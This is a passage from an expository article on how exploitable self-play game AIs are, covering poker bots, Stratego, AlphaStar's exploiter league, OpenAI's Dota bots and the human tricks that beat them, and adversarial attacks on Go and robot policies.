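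Bowling's team announced in 2015 that they had essentially solved the two-player limit game. They used a variant called CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero so that the program returns to an action as soon as it starts to look useful. The computation went through the entire game 1,579 times in 68.5 days, on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb. The team estimated that a perfect exploiter playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind Cepheus.

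With CFR+, the exploitability of the current policy also fell towards zero, although the general proof covers only the average policy. The team calculated the exploitability of both policies, found the average more exploitable and discarded it. They could compare the two because the limit game is just small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly.

The same calculation showed how little matches can reveal about exploitability:

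| Program | Exploitability (mbb) | Average loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2007 | 276 | 26 |
| Polaris, 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean, 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean, 2011 | 106 | 8 |

The 2008 version of Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals, although a perfect exploiter could have won 235 mbb from it. The 2009 version of Hyperborean was nearly twice as exploitable but lost less to Cepheus than Polaris did. Cepheus played close to equilibrium and did not try to find its opponents' weaknesses, so it left most of them unexploited.

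After the announcement, members of the public played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus online. Bowling and colleagues sorted the 821 most active usernames into five groups by their results in half of their games, then measured each group's results in the other half. The best group lost 87 mbb a hand. Probably few of these players were professionals, but Cepheus's low exploitability protects it against professionals too.

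### Claudico and the bets it had to round

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips. The two-player version has too many possible situations for a computer to go through them all even once, so designers solved a smaller game, known as an abstraction, which allowed only a few bet sizes and treated similar hands as identical. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program translated it into one of the allowed sizes.

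Claudico, built by Noam Brown, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, worked this way. It ran CFR on a supercomputer for several months. To translate a bet of x times the pot lying between two known sizes A and B, it chose the smaller size, A, with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / [(B − A)(1 + x)]

If an opponent bet 100 chips into a pot of 500, for example, x was 0.2. If the nearest sizes were 0 (a check) and 0.25, the formula would give 1/6, so Claudico would have responded one time in six as though the opponent had checked.

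In April and May 2015, Claudico played 80,000 hands against Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, all leading specialists in the two-player game. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt each hand twice, with the human and computer cards swapped. The professionals won 732,713 chips, or about 92 mbb a hand. The result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

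Two hands that Ganzfried analysed show how translation could lead to bad folds. In one, Claudico held an ace and a four and had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. Because it had rounded down an earlier raise, it looked up a response for a pot in which it had put only about 7,000. It folded, although it needed only about a 25% chance of winning to justify calling and had a 33% chance. In the other, a professional raised by slightly less than the smallest raise Claudico's strategy covered. The formula gave a 3% chance of treating this raise as a call, and the random draw produced that result. Claudico later folded a strong hand after committing about three quarters of its chips.

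Each mistake was unlikely on any given hand, but Ganzfried warned that the mistakes could add up against people who knew about them and tried to cause them. Polk thought translation was Claudico's biggest weakness. Self-play could not correct it, because the copies played a version of poker without the professionals' bet sizes.

Another apparent weakness may not have lost Claudico any money. It sometimes bluffed with enormous bets, in one case about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700. Ganzfried and Polk thought it chose the wrong hands for these bluffs. For example, when three of the shared cards are spades, a bluffer should prefer to hold a spade, because that makes the opponent less likely to have a flush. The designers removed the large bets partway through the match. Kim later told Ganzfried that, according to the professionals' analysis, the bets had been making money for Claudico.

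### A cheap attacker against the best programs of 2016

Claudico's loss did not show how much a better-informed opponent could have won. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a simple attacker called local best response to find out how exploitable such programs were. The attacker can look up how the program would act with any hand. It starts by treating all possible private hands as equally likely, then updates the probabilities after each action. If the program raises twice as often with a pair of aces as with a pair of nines, a raise doubles the odds of aces relative to nines.

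The attacker then compares its options, assuming for each that either the program folds at once or neither player bets again before the cards are shown. The assumption is crude, but the attacker still plays legal poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. The top three that year had finished within 24 mbb a hand in matches against each other. Against the attacker's best settings, the four programs lost between 3,302 and 5,062 mbb a hand, compared with the 750 a player would lose by folding every hand.

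Most of the losses came from treating different hands as identical. The attacker won at least 2,597 mbb from each program even when it bet only the size of the pot or all its chips, which the programs' abstractions almost always included. But distinguishing every hand left less computing power for handling different bet sizes. Another program distinguished every hand, but its abstraction included only pot-sized and all-in bets. Its exploitability was just 90 mbb against opponents who kept to those bets, but it lost 2,403 mbb when the attacker used others.

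The attacker could also miss weaknesses, as in Timbers and colleagues' chess experiment. The attacker lost 536 mbb a hand when it could use only the two bets that this last program knew, although a perfect exploiter would have won 90 mbb a hand.

Claudico was not among the programs tested, but it relied on the same kind of abstraction. If it was similarly exploitable, the professionals won only a small part of what they could have won. They had to infer its policy from the hands they saw, while local best response had direct access to the policy of the program it played.

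### Libratus and its overnight repairs

In January 2017, a new Carnegie Mellon program called Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Kim, Les, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay. The four players shared $200,000, with larger payments for those who did better against the program. Libratus won by 147 mbb a hand, or about 1.77 million chips, and beat each of them. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), give a p-value of 0.0002. The calculation treats the hands as independent, although both sides changed their play during the match.

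The program had three parts. The first was a "blueprint" policy for the whole game, which the program learned by CFR self-play in a simplified version of the game, called an abstraction. The abstraction grouped similar hands only in the last two betting rounds.

From the third betting round, or earlier if little of the hand remained, the second part replaced the blueprint by computing a new, more detailed policy for the rest of the hand. This policy distinguished every possible hand and included the opponent's actual bet, so Libratus no longer had to round the bet at this stage. Libratus also varied its own bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand, which gave the professionals new sizes to deal with.

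Earlier programs had made this kind of calculation by assuming that the opponent had followed the blueprint so far, which an opponent could exploit by playing differently. Libratus mostly used a safer method. While calculating the new policy, it gave an imaginary opponent a choice for every hand she might hold. She could play on or take roughly what that hand would have earned against the blueprint. Libratus looked for the policy that gave her the least reason to play on. In one small test game, the blueprint alone had an exploitability of 41 mbb. The older method raised this to 397, while the safer one cut it to 10. In another test game, the opponent could use a bet size missing from the blueprint. Rounding the bet gave an exploitability of 1,465 mbb, and calculating a response to it instead reduced this to 119.

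The third part worked between playing sessions. Libratus still rounded bets in the first two rounds, and the professionals looked for sizes that it handled badly. According to IBTimes UK's *Humanity folds*, they said they would share strategies every night. Each night, Libratus ranked the first-round bet sizes they had used that day by how often they came up and how far they were from any size it already covered. It chose three and calculated responses to them, then added to the blueprint any responses that were accurate enough by morning.

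Kim told the newspaper site TribLive that "we were literally one step behind Libratus every day". He explained in its article *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* that each weakness the players thought they had found either turned out not to exist or was repaired.

To make the repairs, Libratus generally calculated an equilibrium response to each new bet size and did not try to exploit the professionals' habits, since doing so could have opened new weaknesses. In this respect the match resembled Epstein's "lesson and practice" training, with the professionals as the experts.

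### How much did the repairs contribute?

Libratus was already strong before it played the professionals. Brown told Pempus of *Card Player* magazine that it had beaten Claudico by 100 to 120 mbb a hand in earlier tests, more than the professionals had in 2015. It had also beaten Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer competition, by 63 ± 28 mbb a hand. The blueprint alone lost to that program by 8 ± 15 mbb, so most of the advantage came from the calculations Libratus made during play. These used methods closely related to the self-play that produced the blueprint.

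Deleting rarely used actions from the blueprint improved its result against Baby Tartanian8 to a win of 18 mbb. Brown and Sandholm warned that such changes also make a program more predictable and therefore easier to exploit. A designer who tested the program only against other frozen systems would have kept the change and made the program weaker against people.

The score partway through the match gives a rough idea of what the repairs might have added. Spice and Allen (2017), in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*, reported that Libratus was 459,154 chips ahead after nine days and 49,240 hands, or about 93 mbb a hand. The final result implies a rate of about 185 mbb a hand over the remaining 70,760 hands. This rise is consistent with the repairs helping, but luck alone would produce a difference this large about a quarter of the time, and the professionals may also have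 tired or tried riskier strategies. A second copy of Libratus playing without repairs would have given a better comparison.

Self-play and calculation during play therefore explain why Libratus was strong from the start, but the match does not show how it would have done without updates, because the program changed almost every night of the 20 days the professionals had to look for weaknesses. A company that deploys a self-trained system without updating it would not have the same protection.

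### Pluribus at a table of six

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented two years later, did play as a frozen system. It also played six-player games, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing and CFR is not certain to find an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) illustrates the difficulty with a game in which several players each choose a point on a ring and try to stay as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if each player picks a different arrangement and takes a place in it, the resulting points will probably not be evenly spaced.

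They therefore set out to build a program that would beat strong people in practice. Pluribus learned its blueprint by playing against copies of itself for eight days on a single 64-core server, which cost about $144 to rent. After the first betting round, it searched for a better policy during play. The search allowed each player to continue by following the blueprint or by leaning towards folding, calling or raising. A policy that worked against only one of these four would score badly, so the search favoured more balanced play.

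The professionals who played it had each won more than $1 million at poker. In one experiment, five of them at a time, from a pool of 13, played 10,000 hands with one copy of Pluribus over 12 days. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method that removes much of the luck from the results:

| Opponents | Hands | Pluribus's average win (mbb) | Standard error | One-sided p-value |
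|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Elias and Ferguson combined | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
| Elias alone | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson alone | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |

Everyone kept the same alias throughout the first experiment, so the players could track each other's habits. Pluribus's winnings stayed fairly steady, which Brown and Sandholm took as a sign that the professionals had not found a weakness to exploit. But the professionals had much less time to look for one than Libratus's opponents did, since each person in the pool played fewer than 4,000 hands on average, compared with about 30,000 per person against Libratus.

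The experiments show that self-play can produce a profitable six-player policy without a theoretical guarantee, at least against professionals playing separately. They did not test the policy against opponents who cooperated, as two of the players did in the earlier game of heads and tails. The professionals did not know who else was taking part, and the copies of Pluribus could not deliberately cooperate against Elias or Ferguson. In a real game, two people could agree in advance to play together against the program.

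### Stratego and opponents who know the program is frozen

Stratego has only two players but far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights another piece. The aim is to capture the opponent's flag. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em, so the methods poker programs use to track an opponent's cards are impractical in Stratego.

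DeepMind's program DeepNash learned by self-play alone and reached third place on Gravon, a Stratego website, in 2022. It won 42 of the 50 games that counted. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who had played DeepNash, predicted in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that it would also do very well at the World Championship.

At a demonstration during the 2023 championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains why Gravon had been a weak test. Most strong players had left the site. Those who remained did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses particular to programs and could not know that a trick that worked once would be safe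 to repeat.

Sokota's team tested their own program, Ataraxos, very differently. They arranged 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and told him that the program would not adapt to his play. He had time to prepare between games and received a $1,000 fee, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. De Boer considered the program's inability to adapt a large handicap.

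Ataraxos learned through self-play with a penalty for moving too far from random play. The penalty was strong at first, when the program changed its policy in large steps, and weakened as the steps became smaller. This kept the two copies from endlessly cycling through strategies that counter each other. When Sokota and colleagues weakened it too quickly, the policy lost its randomness and often became easy to exploit.

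During a game, the program searched for moves by guessing the hidden pieces and playing out possible continuations with copies of itself on both sides. A second penalty kept the search's result close to what the program had learned in training. Without this penalty, its rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it achieved without search. The search had fitted its moves too closely to the habits of the program's copies, which other opponents did not share.

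Niemeijer had longer to adapt in Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. He first played 50 games against a version of Ataraxos that did not search, winning 21, losing 26 and drawing 3. He then played 50 against the full program, which arranged its pieces the same way and played in a similar style. He won only 14, lost 31 and drew 5. The added search more than made up for whatever he had learned, so the comparison does not show how much that helped him.

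Self-play has since produced a strong program for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, put their program on the game's public two-player ladder for two months, and it ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It also beat the two strongest human players, by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. The longer series is a harder test of resistance to gaming, since a player has many chances over 256 games to find a weakness and use it again.

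## StarCraft and Dota: training against a population, then playing the public

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are video games with professional players and large prizes. Both run in real time and hide part of the map from each side, and a single game involves thousands of decisions. Bowling's team worked through limit hold'em exhaustively, but no computer can do that for either of these games. DeepMind built AlphaStar for StarCraft II. OpenAI built a one-on-one bot for Dota 2 in 2017 and then OpenAI Five, which played the full game between teams of five. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both trained against opponents from earlier in training as well as the latest copies of themselves.

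A policy that trains only against its latest copy can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. In StarCraft, an early attack beats a player who has put everything into the economy, strong defences stop the early attack, and a player who focuses on the economy outgrows one who spent too much on defences.

Neural networks also forget, because a single set of weights has to hold everything the policy can do. Once the copies stop attacking early, no training game rewards defending against early attacks, and later changes to the weights can erase that skill. If that happens, the policy will be unprepared for a person who attacks early. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) calls this "strategy collapse". The system needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its previous version, so it loses its ability to handle other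 opponents.

The usual remedy is an opponent population, a varied set of opponents that takes the place of the single current copy.

### How large a population?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the strategies for a game people enjoy playing form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the top because the strongest players have few styles left to choose from. It is also narrow at the bottom, since there are few ways to lose to everyone. The middle is wide because it contains many styles, each with its own counters.

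They proved that the middle can be enormous. Suppose each player can use early moves to send the other n bits of information while either can still win. One can then write strategies that use these moves to announce an identification number, then look up in a shared table which player is supposed to win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a circle of about 2^n strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody would seriously play this way, but the proof means that one can't collect every strategy in the middle of the top and train against them all.

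Their claim about population size comes from a simpler model in which strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and circles occur only within a layer. Training keeps a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaces one with a newcomer that beats every current member. The newcomer cannot come from a layer below the best member's, because it would lose to that member. If the population can hold that whole layer, newcomers from it eventually run out, and the next one has to come from a higher layer.

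For example, if a layer holds three styles that beat each other in a ring, a population of one can cycle among them indefinitely. Only a strategy from a higher layer can beat a population that contains all three. In general, the population must be at least as large as the widest layer it has not yet climbed past. A system that starts out fairly strong, perhaps because it has learned from human games, may therefore need fewer opponents.

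Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on samples of roughly 1,000 strategies from each of nine real games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. They started with the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member of the population with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled among the same strategies. Larger ones became stronger before they started cycling, and above a critical size almost every run reached the best strategies. In the Disc game, an artificial game made up of cycles, no population was large enough.

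Designers can't use the theory to choose a population size, since measuring the widest layer generally means going through the whole game. The theory also offers limited protection against gaming. Real games do not have clean layers. In the version of the theory that allows for this, a stronger group of strategies is only guaranteed to do at least as well as a weaker group when each plays its best mixture, so a member of the weaker group may still beat a member of the stronger one. If a company deploys a single policy, an opponent needs only one strategy that beats it, even if that strategy does poorly against everyone else.

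### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies, each playing one of three "races" with different units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. With imitation alone, including extra training on games won by very strong players, it ranked above 84% of human players.

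AlphaStar continued to use human game records during self-play. Training penalized it when its choices moved away from those of the imitation policy, and in some games rewarded it for following a build order taken from a human game. Without this help, training would probably have missed whole strategies. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first builds aircraft, because it flies them badly, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps that would make the aircraft worthwhile. The records also kept the training opponents' play closer to how people play.

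Self-play took place in a "league" of 12 learning systems of three kinds:

- Three main agents, one per race, were the systems DeepMind intended to deploy. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against saved players from the whole history of the league. The remaining 15% were against old main agents they could no longer beat and old main exploiters.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents. When one of them could beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had run out of time, the league saved a copy of it and reset it to the imitation policy to start again.
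- Six league exploiters trained against all the saved players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. After saving a copy of one, the league reset it a quarter of the time.

An exploiter only had to find something that worked against its targets, not play well in general, much like the attacker in Timbers and colleagues' Go experiment. In AlphaStar, unlike in that experiment, the main agents then trained against what the exploiters had found. Over 44 days the league saved almost 900 players.

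With so many saved players, the choice of opponent matters. Fictitious play gives every past version equal weight, but a strong agent would spend most of its time beating opponents it already knows how to beat. AlphaStar favoured the difficult ones. If w(B) is an agent's win rate against player B, the chance of drawing B is

(1 − w(B))^p / [sum over all candidates C of (1 − w(C))^p]

where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent has three possible opponents and beats them in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p = 2 their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it draws them about 1%, 28% and 71% of the time. With p = 1 the shares would be 7%, 36% and 57%.

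The effect is greatest when only one player in a large league can exploit the agent. Suppose an agent beats 899 saved players 95% of the time but beats the 900th only 10% of the time. If it chose opponents evenly, it would face the 900th in about one game in 900. With p = 2, it faces that player in about 26% of games, so the weakness strongly influences training.

The same rule would train a beginner poorly, because a beginner learns little from losing every game. Struggling main agents and main exploiters therefore used the weight w(1 − w), which favours opponents of similar strength. In the three-opponent example, this gives shares of 18%, 50% and 32%.

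### What each part of the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues removed parts of the system to see how much each one mattered, using a smaller setup with one map and one race. The Elo ratings below come from games against a fixed set of other programs. The last column measures how well a league does against a rival league when each plays its best mixture of members. A higher figure means the league is harder to exploit.

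| League members | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

Exploiters therefore improved the main agents' ordinary results somewhat and the league's resistance to exploitation a great deal.

Another test compared ways of choosing opponents in a league without exploiters. Playing only the latest agents gave an Elo of 1519, close to the 1540 from a mixture of the latest agents and difficult past players. But the worst win rate against any past version, averaged over training, was 46% with only the latest agents and 69–71% with each method that included past players. The difference in Elo therefore reflected little of the forgetting. Training only against past players prevented forgetting, but Elo fell to 1273 when the league favoured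 difficult opponents and 1143 when it chose them evenly.

Human data made the largest difference. Elo was 149 without it, 936 with imitation alone, and 1540 with self-play that made full use of the data.

The results of the full league fit the spinning-top picture quite well. Vinyals and colleagues looked for circles of three players in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Among the saved players of one race, they counted about 3 million circles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. The main agents also improved against 17 strategies they had not met in training, such as an early attack with flying units. This is better evidence of robustness than their results against the league, but people at DeepMind had picked the strategies and other programs carried them out.

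Later work suggests that AlphaStar's exploiters missed weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) gave each exploiter a goal to pursue and reported that this made them much better at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the league. It also trained agents to model what their opponent was doing and respond during the game.

### AlphaStar against people

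StarCraft professionals had easily beaten earlier programs by provoking mistakes. In its announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind said it hoped league training could help make AI systems safer and more robust in general. People had little opportunity to test this in AlphaStar's matches.

In December 2018, an early AlphaStar played five private games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. TLO was not playing his usual race, and AlphaStar could take in everything visible on the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around. Most importantly for anyone trying to exploit the system, DeepMind drew a different agent from the league for each game. This was a sensible defence, but it meant that neither player could study a fixed policy, since a bad habit spotted in one game might not appear in the next.

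MaNa played again on a live stream in January 2019 and beat a new prototype that had to move a camera. According to Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019), he exploited the prototype's shortcomings, and DeepMind had not had a chance to test it against a professional beforehand. The camera version had been almost as strong as the full-view version on DeepMind's internal scale, so the company had little warning of these shortcomings from results against other agents.

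One game is not enough to show why the prototype lost. The prototype had trained for only seven days and had a harder task than the December agents. MaNa had already played five games against similar agents and had a month to think about them.

Later that year, a new AlphaStar with a camera and tighter limits on how fast it could act played on Battle.net, the game's public matchmaking service. The final version played 30 games with each race and reached the top league with all three, ranking above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Its opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment, but AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, and the service chose who played whom. DeepMind had cut short an earlier round because AlphaStar's anonymity was compromised after 50 games, and it spread the final games over several accounts to make the system harder to identify.

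These conditions were good for measuring strength against ordinary play. But like DeepNash's opponents on Gravon, the players did not know when they were facing a program, and a player who found a trick could not arrange a rematch. Vinyals and colleagues say the games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

### Tricks against the 2017 Dota bot

OpenAI gave the public much more freedom. In Dota 2, each player controls a "hero" who gains strength and buys items during the game. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base along fixed paths defended by towers. The usual game has five heroes on each side, but OpenAI's first bot played a one-on-one version.

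OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a week in August 2017 when top players played against the bot while the company was still improving it. On Monday, the professional Pajkatt won a game by buying a magic wand unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight it seemed likely to win, then healed with the wand and other items. The bot was generally good at judging fights, but it had never faced an early wand because OpenAI had limited training to a few dozen sets of items that didn't include Pajkatt's. The gap resembles the missing bet sizes that hurt Claudico. OpenAI added Pajkatt's items to the list and continued training.

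Three days later Sumail, regarded as the best one-on-one player, lost 6–0 to the latest version and called it unbeatable. He then won two of three games against the previous day's version, which had beaten another leading player 10–0. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a strong player might learn a lot about the bot in a few games.

OpenAI then set the bot up at The International, the game's annual world championship, and let visitors try to beat it by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of trick that worked:

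- A player could make the bot's creeps chase her as soon as they appeared. After she had done this repeatedly, dozens of them would be following her around the map instead of fighting, and the bot's tower would eventually fall.
- Two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, made a player much faster than the bot at the start. She could use that speed to kill its hero early and then press her advantage to kill it again.
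- A very skilled player could kill the bot almost immediately by landing three to five hits in quick succession with a spell that is difficult to aim.

Two copies that are both trying to win in the usual way may never lead a crowd of creeps around the map, so neither learns how to respond. OpenAI thought it could fix each weakness as it had dealt with the early wand, but concluded that the five-on-five game would need a system that could handle strange situations it had never seen.

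### OpenAI Five and its past versions

OpenAI Five trained for ten months, starting in June 2018, without any records of human games. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. Each past version i had a score q(i), and the chance of drawing it was proportional to e^q(i). When the current version beat it, the score fell:

new q(i) = old q(i) − 0.01 / (N × p(i))

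Here N is the number of past versions and p(i) is the chance of drawing version i. With 100 past versions, one drawn at the average rate of 1% loses 0.01 for each defeat, while one drawn 10% of the time loses 0.001. Without this correction, versions drawn often would drop down the list just because they played more. A past version kept its score when it won, so versions that could still win stayed in use. Each new version started with the highest score then on the list.

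OpenAI Five's training was simpler than AlphaStar's league. Its opponents were all earlier versions of itself, and none trained specifically to find its weaknesses. To add variety, Berner and colleagues randomised the heroes on each team, their starting strength and the items they bought. At one point the five heroes had settled into moving as a group and fighting whatever they met, so OpenAI also assigned heroes to random parts of the map and penalised them for leaving. A later test suggested that these assignments and penalties had not been necessary.

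Fixed scripts, not learned behavior, controlled the courier that delivered items and set the order in which heroes bought them. OpenAI also limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes and removed a few items that let one player control several units.

In August 2018, OpenAI Five beat a professional team, Team Secret, in 17 minutes, then lost two longer games to the team the same day. Later that month, OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International. After much more training, it won all 12 major games that Berner and colleagues list between October 2018 and April 2019. The last two were against OG, the reigning world champions.

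### Four days open to the public

OpenAI (2019) knew that people could exploit its one-on-one bot and wanted to find out whether they could also exploit OpenAI Five. From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five in an online "Arena". Unlike AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net, the players knew what they were facing, could play it again and could share what they learned. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) describes the Arena bot as the same one that had beaten OG.

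OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It won 7,215 (99.4%) and lost 42 games to 29 teams. The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes before play had properly begun. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games (99.0%).

It took 459 games for anyone to win, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The losses were also very unevenly spread, and one team won ten games. If each of the 29 successful teams won at least once, at most four repeat wins remain for all the others. (Engadget reports that three other teams won three in a row, which would take six, so the published counts do not quite agree.)

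The site ONE Esports describes how the ten-win team played. The team avoided the large group fights at which OpenAI Five excelled and attacked buildings in separate parts of the map. It killed creeps before they could reach its base, which made its buildings harder to damage. Its heroes also used invisibility to escape and to attack buildings, because OpenAI Five handled invisible opponents poorly. Finally, the team bought items that do extra damage to buildings and quickly destroyed the enemy's main structure, which OpenAI Five was slow to defend.

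Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, thought that more training could teach the system about invisibility but would not change the weaknesses in its scripted parts. Self-play could not improve those parts, just as it could not improve TD-Gammon's doubling decisions.

### What a 99% win rate measures

A system's win rate against the public is an average over everyone who plays it, while its exploitability depends on the single most effective opponent. Suppose one team in 200 knows a trick that always beats the system, and every other team always loses. The system wins 99.5% of its games. If half the teams learn the trick, it wins only 50%, although the system hasn't changed.

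Such tricks had some chance to spread during the Arena. Players discussed weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, and Brockman told GamesBeat that the community had catalogued them. But OpenAI Five's overall win rate stayed very high, so he concluded that nobody had found the easy tricks that work against bots with hand-written rules. The winners' ratings support his conclusion. The 115 players who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of 6,500, when about 95% of Dota players were below 5,000, so the successful tactics probably required considerable skill, unlike the cheap items that worked against the 2017 bot.

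But the test lasted only four days, and the average team played two or three games, hardly enough to learn how the system behaved and practise a response. According to GamesBeat, teams that won at least once had a 24% win rate. That figure overstates their strength because it leaves out equally good teams that happened to lose every game, but it shows how different the results could look for a small group. The test was too short to show whether other teams would have learned to copy the ten-win team after a month.

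A later OpenAI experiment shows more clearly how beatable OpenAI Five was. In May and June 2019, the company trained a new system, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of its training setup. Berner and colleagues report that Rerun went on to win more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. Rerun was simply a stronger player; it had not trained specifically to beat OpenAI Five, and no human team could have played like it. But its results show that a system can beat almost everyone in a large public trial and still have close to the worst possible score for exploitability.

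## Go: a superhuman program that people learned to beat

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A group with no liberties comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

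Go is a two-player zero-sum game in which both players see the whole board, so the guarantee of an equilibrium strategy would fully apply. Programs that learned by self-play overtook the best human players in about 2017. A few years later, an amateur playing without a computer's help won 14 of 15 games against one of them.

### How AlphaZero and KataGo learn

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi from self-play alone, and most strong Go programs have since followed its method. One is KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019 for anyone to download. Wu named it after kata, the karate forms that people practise without an opponent, according to Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

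A program of this kind combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability to each possible next move and estimates who will win. The search then tries out moves on an imagined board, adding one new position at a time. On its way to each new position, it repeatedly follows the move a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average estimated chance of winning after move a, based on the search so far. P(a) is the probability the network initially assigned to move a. N counts how often the search has passed through the current position, N(a) counts how often it chose move a there, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has rarely tried.

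Suppose c is 1 and the search has passed through a position 100 times. It has tried one move 80 times, with Q = 0.55 and P = 0.6, which gives a score of 0.55 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.62. It has tried a second move 15 times, with Q = 0.50 and P = 0.3, which gives a score of 0.50 + 0.3 × 10/16 = 0.69, so it tries the second move next. An untried move to which the network gave a probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of only 0.01. The search can therefore correct many of the network's errors, but it is slow to try moves to which the network gives a very low probability, and it relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves.

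In self-play, the program uses this search to choose moves for both sides. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the search's move choices and its estimates match the actual winners. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

Wu greatly reduced the computation this process needed. He let the network combine information from the whole board at once, and trained it to predict extra things, such as which player would own each point at the end of the game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo's strongest network of 2022, without search, played about as well as a top-100 European player. When it searched with 4,096 visits per move, it was much stronger than the best human players.

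### Attackers trained to beat one frozen program

Adam Gleave and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that a policy trained by self-play could fail badly against an opponent trained only to beat it. Their victims were simulated robots that had learned by self-play to wrestle, to shoot and save penalty kicks, and to run past each other. Gleave's team stopped a victim's training, then trained an attacker against it. Czempin and Gleave (2022) report in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that the attackers needed 3% as many training steps as the victims. In one game, the attacker had to stop the victim from getting past. It fell over and curled into a ball, which was enough to make the victim lose its balance.

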